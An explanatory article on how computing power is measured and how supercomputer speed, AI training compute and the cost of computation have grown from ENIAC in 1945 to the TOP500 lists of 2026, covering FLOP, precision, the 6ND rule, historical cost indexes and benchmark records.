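# Growth in supercomputing and AI computing power since the 1940s

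## What computing power means and how it is measured

Computing power is the amount of arithmetic a computer can do in a given time. A supercomputer is far faster than the ordinary computers of its day, and modern ones achieve this by using thousands of processors on a single problem. Governments and universities have used supercomputers since the mid-twentieth century for weapons design, weather forecasting and physics. More recently, companies have built comparable machines to train artificial intelligence, which means using a very large set of examples to adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs become useful. The fastest computer of 2026 is several hundred trillion times faster than the fastest of 1945, and since about 2010 the amount of computing that goes into leading AI models has grown at an even higher annual rate.

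Engineers measure this growth in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts, such as 3.7 × 0.052. The amount of work in a computation is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a computer in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Larger units of speed are the teraflop (10^12 FLOP/s), the petaflop (10^15 FLOP/s) and the exaflop (10^18 FLOP/s).

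Dividing the total FLOP a job requires by a computer's speed gives the time the job takes. In June 2026, LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts its speed at 2.198 exaflops. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases on AI, puts the training of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. LineShine would take 38 hours to do that much computation at 2.198 exaflops. GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would take 105 days. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and would take a little over seven years. These estimates assume that all FLOP are equivalent, which is often not the case.

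### Peak speed and measured speed

A machine's theoretical peak is calculated by multiplying its number of processing cores by the clock ticks per second and the operations each core can finish in one tick. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion ticks per second, so its stated peak of 2.736 exaflops corresponds to 128 operations per core per tick. TOP500 (2026) calculates peaks from the advertised clock rate, though processors may run above it.

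No machine sustains its peak on real work, because the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other processors. How long they wait depends on the task. On High Performance Linpack (HPL), the benchmark behind the TOP500 ranking, LineShine reaches 80 percent of its peak. On HPCG, a test with data-access patterns closer to those of many scientific programs, it has the highest score in the world at 22 petaflops, which is 0.8 percent of its peak.

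The choice between peak and measured speed can change which machine ranks first. Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* gives El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, a theoretical peak of 2.821 exaflops. That is higher than LineShine's peak, but El Capitan's HPL result is only 1.809 exaflops, 64 percent of its own peak.

Performance figures for AI machines are usually peak speeds. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) define a cluster's performance as the sum of its chips' advertised maximum speeds. To estimate its speed during an actual training run, they assume 40 percent of that total.

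### Precision

Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that a computer uses to store each number. A 64-bit floating-point number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, a 16-bit number about three, and an 8-bit number roughly one. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions generally need 64 bits because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers because each output depends on many small contributions, none of which has to be exact.

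A chip can process more short numbers than long ones in the same time. It multiplies digit by digit, much as people do on paper, and needs a small circuit for every pair of digits. A 64-bit format has 53 binary digits to multiply, which makes 53 × 53 = 2,809 pairs, while the standard 16-bit format has 11, which makes 121. The same area of silicon can therefore hold many more 16-bit multipliers. Shorter numbers also take up less room in memory and on the wires that carry data, so the chip can fetch four 16-bit numbers in the time it needs for one 64-bit number.

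Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and its later B300 show the effect.

| Peak speed in teraflops | 64-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 |
| B300 (GB300 version) | 1.3 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

Halving the width of the numbers from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed, as expected. The gap between 64 bits and 16 is far wider because Nvidia has given most of the arithmetic circuitry to short numbers. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood lists the speeds of the B300, which has almost no 64-bit capacity, whereas its predecessor, the B200, had 37 teraflops at 64 bits. Nvidia specifies 100 teraflops at 64 bits for a rack of 72 B300s. Matching LineShine's 64-bit peak would take about 27,000 of these racks, or nearly two million chips.

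NVIDIA's data sheet lists 1,979 teraflops for the H100 at 16 bits, twice the figure in the table. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing centre's guide to the chip, explains that this is the speed "with sparsity" and that the ordinary speed is half. Sparsity here means two of every four numbers in a block are zero, so the hardware can skip them. Most training does not meet that condition, and careful comparisons use the "dense" speed, which assumes no skipping.

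For these reasons, the headline figures for a scientific machine and an AI cluster can't be compared directly. Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025 and a peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits. El Capitan's 1.809 exaflops is a measured speed at 64 bits. Pilz and colleagues compared the two machines on the same basis and found that El Capitan had 22 percent of Colossus's performance. That makes Colossus between four and five times faster, although its headline figure is 110 times El Capitan's.

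TOP500 also publishes results for a mixed-precision test, HPL-MxP, which does most of its arithmetic in low-precision numbers and then refines the answer. El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops on it, 9.2 times its HPL score. LineShine, which has no dedicated low-precision hardware, comes fourth at 7.92 exaflops, only 3.6 times its HPL score. At that speed, the Grok 4 job would take two years instead of seven. Experts interviewed by Reuters warned that first place on the TOP500 does not make LineShine the world's fastest computer for AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

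### The H100-equivalent

Analysts need a common unit to add up chips of different makes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak dense speed at 8 bits by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By the figures in the table above, one B300 counts as about 2.5. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that the format is now widely used for training at the major labs and for inference (running finished models).

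Like all peak figures, H100-equivalents leave out the links between chips and memory bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Inference depends heavily on both. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported a new index that takes them into account. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Counts of H100-equivalents have therefore recently understated the growth in inference capacity.

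### Training compute and the 6ND rule

Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training one AI model. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A token is counted each time the model processes it.

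The 6 comes from counting the operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model turns its input into a prediction. It multiplies nearly every parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter.

The backward pass calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. It does this in two calculations. The first carries the error back through the parameters to the previous layer. The second combines the error with the layer's inputs from the forward pass to get the correction for each parameter. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter for each token. Adding the forward pass's 2 FLOP brings the total to 6. A trained model only does the forward pass, so running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token.

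GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 3 × 10^23.

The rule leaves out some work, notably the comparisons that a language model makes between tokens, which take a lot of compute in very long texts. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N must count only the parameters in use. The formula fails when training consists largely of other kinds of computation. DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used most of their training compute to simulate games to learn from, and Epoch AI excludes both when it fits its main trend for the largest models.

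Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that peak achieved, and the training time in seconds. At 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, Colossus would run at 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s and finish a training run of Grok 4's size in about 72 days. Estimates from either method normally cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

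### Growth factors and doubling times

Researchers report growth sometimes as a factor per year and sometimes as a doubling time. If a quantity grows by a factor g every year, then after t years it has grown by g^t. Setting g^t = 2 and solving for t gives t = ln 2 / ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm, or in months:

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
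|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 24.7 months | 29× |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 9,500× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 9.8 million× |

The top row is close to the pace of Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's observation, made in 1965 and revised in 1975, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A doubling time of T months converts to an annual growth factor of g = 2^(12/T).

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5× a year. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6× a year, and these growth factors multiply to give roughly the total. At the combined rate, performance doubles in about nine months, compared with about 18 months if only one of the two were growing.

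Small differences in the annual growth factor compound into large differences over several years. Epoch AI summarised the growth of training compute up to May 2024 as 4 to 5× a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 6.0 to 5.2 months. Over five years, the lower rate gives growth of about 1,000× and the higher rate about 3,100×.

### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Growth in computing power can refer to at least five things, each with its own unit and rate. Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The rates for single machines and for computing per watt come from Pilz and colleagues, who take the TOP500 rate from earlier research.

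| Quantity | Example | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the fastest single machine | LineShine: 2.198 exaflops, measured at 64 bits | 1.45× for the TOP500 leader, 1994–2023; 2.5× for leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 |
| Size of the largest training run | Grok 4: about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5× since 2020 |
| World stock of AI chips | More than 15 million H100-equivalents, January 2026 | 2.5× since 2024, for chips sold each quarter |
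| Computing per dollar | Colossus: about 29 gigaflops per dollar of hardware, 16-bit peak | 1.49× since 2023, for AI chips |
| Computing per watt | Colossus: about 670 gigaflops per watt, 16-bit peak | 1.34× for leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 |

The computation used in training runs has grown faster than the performance of the machines, partly because the runs now last longer. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the performance of the largest company-owned machines grew 3.0× a year, measured at the fastest precision each supports, and that training time grew 1.4× a year. Together these give growth of 4.2× a year, the same rate Epoch AI found for the largest training runs between 2018 and 2024.

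The rate for the world stock describes new chips, not the total in existence. Estimates of the total go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it above 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, and in the third quarter of that year Broadcom alone shipped another 2 million as Google's TPUs. These chips also do not all work on one problem. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

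Computing per dollar and computing per watt measure efficiency. An owner can build a much more powerful machine with little improvement in either by buying more chips and electricity. The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9× a year between 2019 and 2025, so most of their 2.5× annual growth in speed came from higher spending.

The earlier complications about peaks and precision also apply to efficiency figures. TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026) ranks machines by HPL performance per watt, and its leader is a small French machine called KAIROS, at 73.28 gigaflops per watt. Colossus appears nine times better at 670, but that figure is a 16-bit peak divided by an estimate of the power the whole site needs, while KAIROS's is based on measured 64-bit speed. The H100 chip alone, at 989 teraflops and up to 700 watts, would score about 1,400. Including the power for servers, network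 and cooling cuts that roughly in half.

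## Reconstructed records of computing speed and cost since 1945

The TOP500 list goes back only to 1993. In the half-century before that, the important machines never all ran the same test, and most of the early ones have long since been scrapped. So economists and historians have had to piece the record together from technical manuals, price lists and old trade literature. The most thorough attempt is *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), in which the Yale economist William Nordhaus collected prices and performance figures for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006.

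### One index from many tests

The index assigns a computing power of 1 to a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. The VAX-11/780, a 1977 minicomputer, scores about 150 million.

Since no single measure covers both clerks and microprocessors, Nordhaus linked several. For machines from before about 1944, most of which could only add, he used addition time. For the period from the Second World War to about 1975, he mainly used a formula that Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published in 1966. A machine scores higher if it has more memory and handles longer numbers, and lower if it spends more time on calculation and on input and output. Knight set the weights by checking how different machines performed on actual applications. For recent decades, Nordhaus used SPEC, a suite of real programs that includes file compression,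 chess and fluid dynamics.

A formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used such series to predict when machines would match the human brain, helps to connect the early devices with the later ones:

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator estimates how much information each operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation in a job with seven additions for every multiplication.

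Putting scores from two tests on the same scale requires a machine that has been run on both. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which extends Nordhaus's method to 2022, links two versions of a SPEC test through a Cisco server that scored 83 on the 2006 version and 9.86 on the 2017 version. Coyle and Hampton multiplied all the 2017 scores by 83 / 9.86, or about 8.4. This preserves the ratios between machines within each version, but if the Cisco server was unusually good at the newer tasks, all the rescaled scores are too low.

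The result also depends on which task is measured. The CDC 6600, a 1964 supercomputer, took 0.4 microseconds to add two numbers and 1 microsecond to multiply them, according to *Functional units in the CDC 6600*, a textbook account. It was 17.5 million times as fast as the clerk at addition, 80 million times as fast at multiplication, and 34 million times as fast on a mix of seven additions to each multiplication. Ideally, an index would weight tasks by their value to users, but Nordhaus found almost no records of which tasks people ran or what they were worth. Many of today's tasks were impossible on early machines. Nordhaus argues that an index based on today's mix of tasks would show an even faster fall in cost.

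To check the chained index for drift, Nordhaus timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer, which took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications. Moravec's formula converted those timings into a score of 470 billion, and the chained index gave the same machine 410 billion. The two scores are close for a chain with so many links, but the test covered only simple arithmetic. The absolute level is less certain. By raw timings, the Dell was roughly 46 billion times as fast as the clerk, who took 7 seconds per addition and 80 per multiplication. Even a tenfold error in the level would change the average growth rate since 1945 by only about four percentage points a year.

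Over shorter periods, the benchmarks can give substantially different results. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar rose 86 percent a year on Nordhaus's index and 68 percent a year on WorldBench, a magazine's test of office computers. Over ten years, those rates compound to 490-fold and 180-fold improvements, respectively.

### The break in the 1940s and the rates since

Progress in computing was slow for almost a century before the Second World War. The best machines of the period were between 10 and 100 times as fast as a clerk. Nordhaus fitted trend lines to the logarithm of cost and found that the trend most likely broke in 1944, although the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

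The data from before 1945 contain large errors. Nordhaus gathered figures on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considers only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same device differ by up to a factor of three. Many early machines could not multiply, so their scores assume that the operator multiplied by repeated addition. Speed also depended on the operator's skill. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion with an abacus added columns of figures in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator needed 120. But errors of this size could not have produced the break, because the median device's computing power rose from 18 in 1900–1939 to about 1,700 in the 1940s and 118,000 in the 1950s.

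The cost of a computation fell at a logarithmic rate of 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 percent a year after 1980. A logarithmic rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost, so a cost that falls at rate r is multiplied by e^(−r) each year. For r = 0.37 the multiplier is 0.69, an ordinary fall of 31 percent, and for r = 0.64 it is 0.53, a fall of 47 percent. The two kinds of rate are almost equal when change is slow and differ more when it is fast. Nordhaus's estimates by decade convert to ordinary rates as follows.

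| Period | Logarithmic rate of fall | Ordinary fall per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 46% | 14 months |

Costs were already falling quickly twenty years before Gordon Moore made his observation about transistors. The table's trend lines show a slowdown in 1975–1985, but when Nordhaus compared the median machines of successive decades, the slowdown appeared in the 1960s and 1970s. He could not determine when it happened or why, and there is no agreed explanation.

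From 1850 to 2006, computing speed increased by a factor of about 2 trillion, and the cost of computation, after inflation, fell by a factor of about 7 trillion. Measured in hours of work at the going wage, the cost fell further, by a factor of 73 trillion, because wages also rose.

From 1990 to 2004 the US government's price index for personal computers fell 25 percent a year after inflation, much more slowly than Nordhaus's cost of computing, which fell 44 percent a year between 1990 and 2002. Government statisticians adjusted prices for a machine's components and features instead of testing its performance. Buyers were also paying for more than computation. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor.

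Other long-run series give similar results, but some of them share data. *Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015) compared four series and found that two, including an earlier version of Nordhaus's, drew heavily on Moravec's data. The growth rate also depends on the measure. In a series by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, instructions per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, while FLOP/s per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years.

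### ENIAC, the CDC 6600 and the Cray-1

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC in 1945 to calculate artillery tables. It did about 5,000 additions a second, as many as 35,000 clerks could do if each addition took a clerk 7 seconds. Its switches were vacuum tubes, in which a small voltage on a metal grid either blocks a stream of electrons or lets it through. Earlier automatic calculators had used relays, in which a magnet pulls a metal contact into place. Electrons move far faster than metal parts, and ENIAC was about 1,000 times as fast as the relay machines, according to *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011).

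LineShine's 2.198 exaflops is about 440 trillion times ENIAC's 5,000 additions a second, which corresponds to growth of 52 percent a year for 81 years. The comparison is loose because ENIAC added decimal numbers without a floating point, whereas LineShine's score comes from a mixture of 64-bit additions and multiplications.

Thornton wrote in *Parallel operation in the Control Data 6600* that by 1960 designers had two main ways to build a faster machine, using faster circuits or doing several things at once. The CDC 6600, which he designed with Seymour Cray at the Control Data Corporation, did both. The first 6600 left the factory in October 1964. It used silicon transistors, which had just become fast enough, and had ten separate units for arithmetic and logic, including an adder, a divider and two multipliers.

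At the 6600's speeds, a machine that did one operation at a time would take 2,400 nanoseconds to compute a × b + c × d, with 1,000 for each multiplication and 400 for the addition. The 6600 could do both multiplications at once and finish in about 1,400 nanoseconds. A control circuit called the scoreboard tracked which units were busy and which results were ready, so that no operation started before its inputs were available.

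The CDC 6600 would have done 4.5 million operations a second if its adder and both multipliers had always been busy. *Supercomputers* (Bell, 2014) gives its speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves linear equations, as 0.48 megaflops (million FLOP/s), about a tenth of that. The measured speed was lower because the machine had to wait for memory and because many operations need the result of the one before.

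Cray left to found his own company in 1972, and in 1976 it delivered the first Cray-1 to Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The Cray-1 was a vector processor, which means a single instruction could apply the same operation to a row of up to 64 numbers. It used a pipeline, which works like an assembly line. The adder split each addition into six steps, each lasting one clock tick (12.5 nanoseconds). As soon as one pair of numbers moved on to the second step, the next pair entered the first. Adding 64 pairs one at a time would take 64 × 6 = 384 ticks. In the pipeline, the first result appeared after 6 ticks and the other 63 followed at one per tick, for a total of 69 ticks.

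The multiplier worked in the same way, and its results could go straight into the adder, an arrangement known as chaining. The machine could finish one addition and one multiplication on every tick, so at 80 million ticks a second its peak speed was 160 megaflops, according to *The CRAY-1*. It reached 26 megaflops on Linpack, partly because of the time needed to move data to and from memory. Linpack spends most of its time multiplying a row by a constant and adding the result to another row, so each pair of operations needs two numbers from memory and sends one back. The Cray-1 could move only one number per tick between its memory and its vector registers, the small, fast stores beside the arithmetic units. Each pair of operations therefore took at least three ticks, which limited the speed to 53 megaflops, before any time lost in starting the pipelines.

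Control Data's vector machine, the STAR-100, had reached customers two years earlier and failed. It had no vector registers, so each operation had to read its inputs from main memory and write its results back. It was also slower than the 6600 on single numbers, and Amdahl's law explains why that was damaging. If a machine does nine-tenths of a job at speed 100 and the rest at speed 1, its average speed is 10 / (9/100 + 1/1), or about 9, because the slow tenth takes up nearly all the time. Bell credits the Cray-1's success partly to its speed on single numbers, which was higher than any earlier machine's.

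### Why the fastest machines outran the typical ones

Gordon Bell, who designed computers at Digital Equipment Corporation and later worked at Microsoft, said in a 2013 talk, *The Supercomputer Class Evolution*, that supercomputers had doubled in speed every year for 50 years. His figures show slower growth. The leading machine's speed rose from 0.48 megaflops in 1964 to 33.9 petaflops in 2013, a factor of about 70 billion. That is 36 doublings in 49 years, or one about every 16 months, which equals growth of 67 percent a year.

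The pace also changed along the way. On the chart in the same talk, speed grows 40 percent a year in the era of Cray's designs and doubles yearly only after supercomputers became clusters of many linked computers. The two machines above fit the slower rate: from the CDC 6600 to the Cray-1, Linpack speed rose 54-fold in 12 years, or 39 percent a year. (Bell's chart also equates 40 percent a year with a hundredfold gain per decade. It is actually 29-fold.)

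Even so, 67 percent a year is much faster than the growth in Nordhaus's sample, where the power of the median device rose about 40 percent a year between the 1960s and the early 2000s. Both figures can be right, because the median and the maximum can grow at different rates. As components get cheaper, manufacturers can offer a faster machine at the same price or a similar machine at a lower one. Bell observed that the second option creates a new class of smaller computers about once a decade, such as minicomputers and then personal computers. Each new class adds many less powerful machines, which holds down the median. In Nordhaus's data, the median device of the 1980s was only twice as powerful as that of the 1970s, although a unit of computing power cost less than a twelfth as much.

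At the top of the market, buyers instead spent more. ENIAC cost about $500,000, and the Cray T90 of 1995, the last of its line, cost $39 million, without adjustment for inflation. As a result, the gap in speed between large and small computers widened. In the early 1950s the machines sold in volume differed in speed by less than a factor of ten, according to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005). By the early 1970s the fastest computers were more than 10,000 times as powerful as the small models sold in large numbers. For the gap to widen a thousandfold in about 20 years, the speed of the fastest computers had to grow roughly 40 percent a year faster than that of the small models.

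Faster machines sometimes cost less per unit of speed than slower ones, and sometimes more. The Cray-1 cost $5 million to $8 million, 20 to 32 times as much as a VAX-11/780 at about $250,000, but it ran Linpack 186 times as fast. By the early 2000s, the smaller machines had the advantage. Nordhaus calculated that IBM's Blue Horizon, which had a list price of $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a 2004 Dell.

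### Computations per kilowatt-hour

Koomey and colleagues added measurements of electricity use to the speed record. For each computer, they divided the number of computations it could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. Between 1946 and 2009 this ratio doubled every 1.57 years, a roughly trillionfold improvement overall. They took most of their speeds from Nordhaus, so their trend is not an independent check on his.

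The energy efficiency of computers improved quickly even before the microchip, doubling every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era. It rose faster during the switch to transistors and more slowly afterward. Designers of tube computers had a strong reason to save power because heat made the tubes fail. Later, shrinking transistors made them cheaper and faster and reduced the electricity they used. This lower power use made laptops and mobile phones practical even though batteries improved much more slowly than chips.

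Energy efficiency has grown more slowly since 2000 than its long-run average. Koomey returned to the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that peak efficiency doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found an efficiency doubling time of 2.29 years for supercomputers from 2008 to 2023. Their performance doubled faster, every 1.85 years, which implies that their electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year. The efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has grown by 1.34× a year, almost the same rate as in the 2008–2023 study.

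### The slower fall in cost since the mid-2010s

Coyle and Hampton matched SPEC scores to the prices of processor chips from 2000 to 2022. They report rates in base-10 logarithms, which look much smaller than the equivalent percentages. In percentages, the cost of computing on a general-purpose processor fell 36 percent a year in 2000–2005, 19 percent in 2005–2015 and only 3 percent in 2015–2022. They chose the dividing years in advance, so the figures show that the decline slowed but not exactly when. Chip shortages during the pandemic may have raised prices at the end of the period, but the slowdown began earlier.

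The 3 percent is an average across four tests, on which costs moved in different directions. Modern processors contain several cores, each able to run its own program, and the extra cores raise scores on the two tests that count how many tasks a machine completes in a given time. On those tests, cost still fell 9 to 11 percent a year after 2015. On the test that times a single floating-point task, cost rose 15 percent a year.

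The cost of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips now used for most AI work, fell faster, by 28 percent a year in 2006–2015 and 17 percent in 2015–2022. The decline in the cost of computing as a whole therefore depends on how much of it ran on GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no data on that share, so they tried several assumptions. The overall cost fell 4 percent a year after 2015 if GPUs' share reached 5 percent by 2022, and 17 percent a year if it reached 50 percent. For AI chips alone, Epoch AI more recently put the rise in computing per dollar at 1.49-fold a year since 2023. That is equivalent to a 33 percent annual fall in cost, close to the pace for general-purpose processors in the early 2000s.

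## The TOP500 benchmark record, 1993 to 2026

Since 1993, the owners of the fastest machines have reported their speeds on the same test, Linpack, so there is no need to link results from different tests. In Linpack, now in a version called HPL, a computer solves a large system of linear equations.

### What HPL measures and who submits a score

A small system of this kind is 2x + y = 5 and 4x + 5y = 13. Subtracting twice the first equation from the second removes x and leaves 3y = 3, so y is 1 and x is 2. HPL applies the same method to much larger systems, with random coefficients and every unknown in every equation.

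In a system of n equations, removing the first unknown changes about n² coefficients, and each change takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Removing the next unknown changes about (n − 1)² coefficients, and so on down to one. These squares add up to roughly n³/3, so solving the system takes about 2n³/3 FLOP. The score is that number divided by the running time. The first machine to lead the list, a CM-5 at Los Alamos, solved 52,224 equations, according to TOP500's *CM-5/1024*. That took 9.5 × 10^13 FLOP and, at its score of 59.7 gigaflops, a little over 26 minutes.

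Owners choose the number of equations, n, and larger systems of equations give better scores. According to parallel.ru's *Top500*, ASCI Red, an Intel machine at Sandia National Laboratories, reached 1.338 teraflops with 235,000 equations but only half that speed with 63,000. The amount of arithmetic grows with n³ and the amount of data only with n², so each coefficient takes part in an average of 2n/3 operations, or about 157,000 for ASCI Red's largest system. With fewer equations, processors have less arithmetic to do for each number they fetch, and they run short of work. The problem solved on the CM-5, for example, would give each of LineShine's cores fewer than 200 coefficients.

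The list began at the University of Mannheim, where Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier abandoned a fixed definition of a supercomputer for a relative one, according to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*. Every June and November since then, they and their successors have ranked the 500 best scores that owners and manufacturers voluntarily submit. Owners can also rerun the test on a machine already listed, so some of the growth comes from tuning and repairs. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led in 2022 with 1.102 exaflops and now scores 1.353.

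### From a thousand processors to 13.8 million cores

Most of the increase in speed since 1993 has come from adding processors and, later, putting many cores on each chip. The scores for the three newest machines below come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

| Machine | First year as No. 1 | Processors or cores | HPL score | Speed per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-5 | 1993 | 1,024 | 59.7 gigaflops | 58 megaflops |
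| ASCI Red | 1997 | 9,152 | 1.338 teraflops | 146 megaflops |
| Frontier | 2022 | 9,066,176 | 1.353 exaflops | 149 gigaflops |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 11,340,000 | 1.809 exaflops | 160 gigaflops |
| LineShine | 2026 | 13,789,440 | 2.198 exaflops | 159 gigaflops |

The core counts aren't strictly comparable. TOP500 counts each block of arithmetic units on a graphics chip as one core, and these blocks make up most of the cores in Frontier and El Capitan. El Capitan combines them with ordinary cores in a single stacked processor. Roadrunner, an IBM machine at Los Alamos, was an early example of the mixed approach, pairing ordinary processors with accelerators related to the chip in Sony's PlayStation 3. In June 2008 it became the first computer to pass a petaflop, at 1.026 petaflops according to R&D World.

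LineShine has no accelerators and runs entirely on general-purpose processors. US export controls kept American GPUs out of reach of the Shenzhen centre, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). Its LX2 processor has 304 working cores and a 64-bit peak of 60.3 teraflops at 690 watts, according to *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026). The manufacturer puts 320 cores on each processor and switches off 16. LineShine's core count implies 45,360 processors, which at 690 watts each would use about three-quarters of the machine's 42.2 megawatts.

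LineShine is about 4.4 × 10^14 times as fast as ENIAC, a figure that comes from multiplying the differences in clock speed, number of cores and operations per tick. ENIAC needed 200 microseconds for an addition, whereas LineShine's clock ticks every 0.65 nanoseconds, or 310,000 times as often. LineShine has 13.8 million cores, while ENIAC counts as one. Each LineShine core completes about 103 operations per tick on HPL, out of a possible 128, because a single instruction can work on a whole row or block of numbers, much as on the Cray-1.

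310,000 × 13.8 million × 103 ≈ 4.4 × 10^14

Of the 14.6 powers of ten gained in speed, the clock contributes 5.5, the number of cores 7.1 and the work per tick 2.0. The clock has contributed much less since the CM-5. LineShine is 37 million times as fast as the CM-5 because it has a clock 48 times as fast, 13,500 times as many cores and 56 times as much work per tick. Clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s, when smaller transistors no longer ran proportionally cooler (the end of Dennard scaling). LineShine's clock runs at 1.55 GHz, slower than the 1.7 GHz Dell that Nordhaus timed for his 2007 paper.

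### The slowdown after 2013

The leading machine's score roughly doubled every year for two decades, and then its growth slowed sharply. The figures for 2003 and 2013 come from TOP500 (2003) and *Fastest supercomputer by year*.

| Period | Leading score at start and end | Total growth | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 – June 2003 | 59.7 gigaflops to 35.86 teraflops | 601× | 1.90× | 13 months |
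| June 2003 – June 2013 | 35.86 teraflops to 33.86 petaflops | 944× | 1.98× | 12 months |
| June 2013 – November 2026 | 33.86 petaflops to 2.198 exaflops | 65× | 1.36× | 27 months |

The last row covers 161 months, so its doubling time is 161 × ln 2 / ln 65, or about 27 months. Because the record moves in jumps, any growth rate depends somewhat on the endpoints. The effect is small here, since stopping in November 2025, when El Capitan still led, gives 26 months. It can be large over shorter periods. For example, the leading score rose 2.5-fold between 2021 and 2022, when Frontier replaced Japan's Fugaku, and has only doubled since.

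These figures are hard to reconcile with the 1.45× annual growth that Pilz and colleagues quote for the TOP500 leader between 1994 and 2023. From the CM-5 to Frontier's 1.194 exaflops in 2023, the leading score grew 20-million-fold, or 1.75× a year. At 1.45× a year, it would have grown only about 70,000-fold in thirty years. The 1.45× rate is much closer to the pace since 2013.

The combined score of all 500 systems is a check that depends less on single machines. It was 108.8 teraflops in June 2001 and 8.21 exaflops in June 2024, a figure from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026). It therefore grew 1.63× a year, doubling every 17 months. By November 2026 the total had reached 19.57 exaflops, so after June 2024 it grew 1.43× a year, doubling every 23 months. Growth in the total has therefore slowed too, though the figures do not show exactly when. Even this slower growth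 depended heavily on the top of the list, where El Capitan and LineShine supplied 35 percent of the increase.

### The November 2026 list

The top ten in November 2026 was the same as in June, with LineShine first. Five machines scored at least one exaflop: LineShine, El Capitan, Frontier, Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory (1.012 exaflops) and JUPITER Booster in Germany (1.000). Together they account for 38 percent of the list's total performance.

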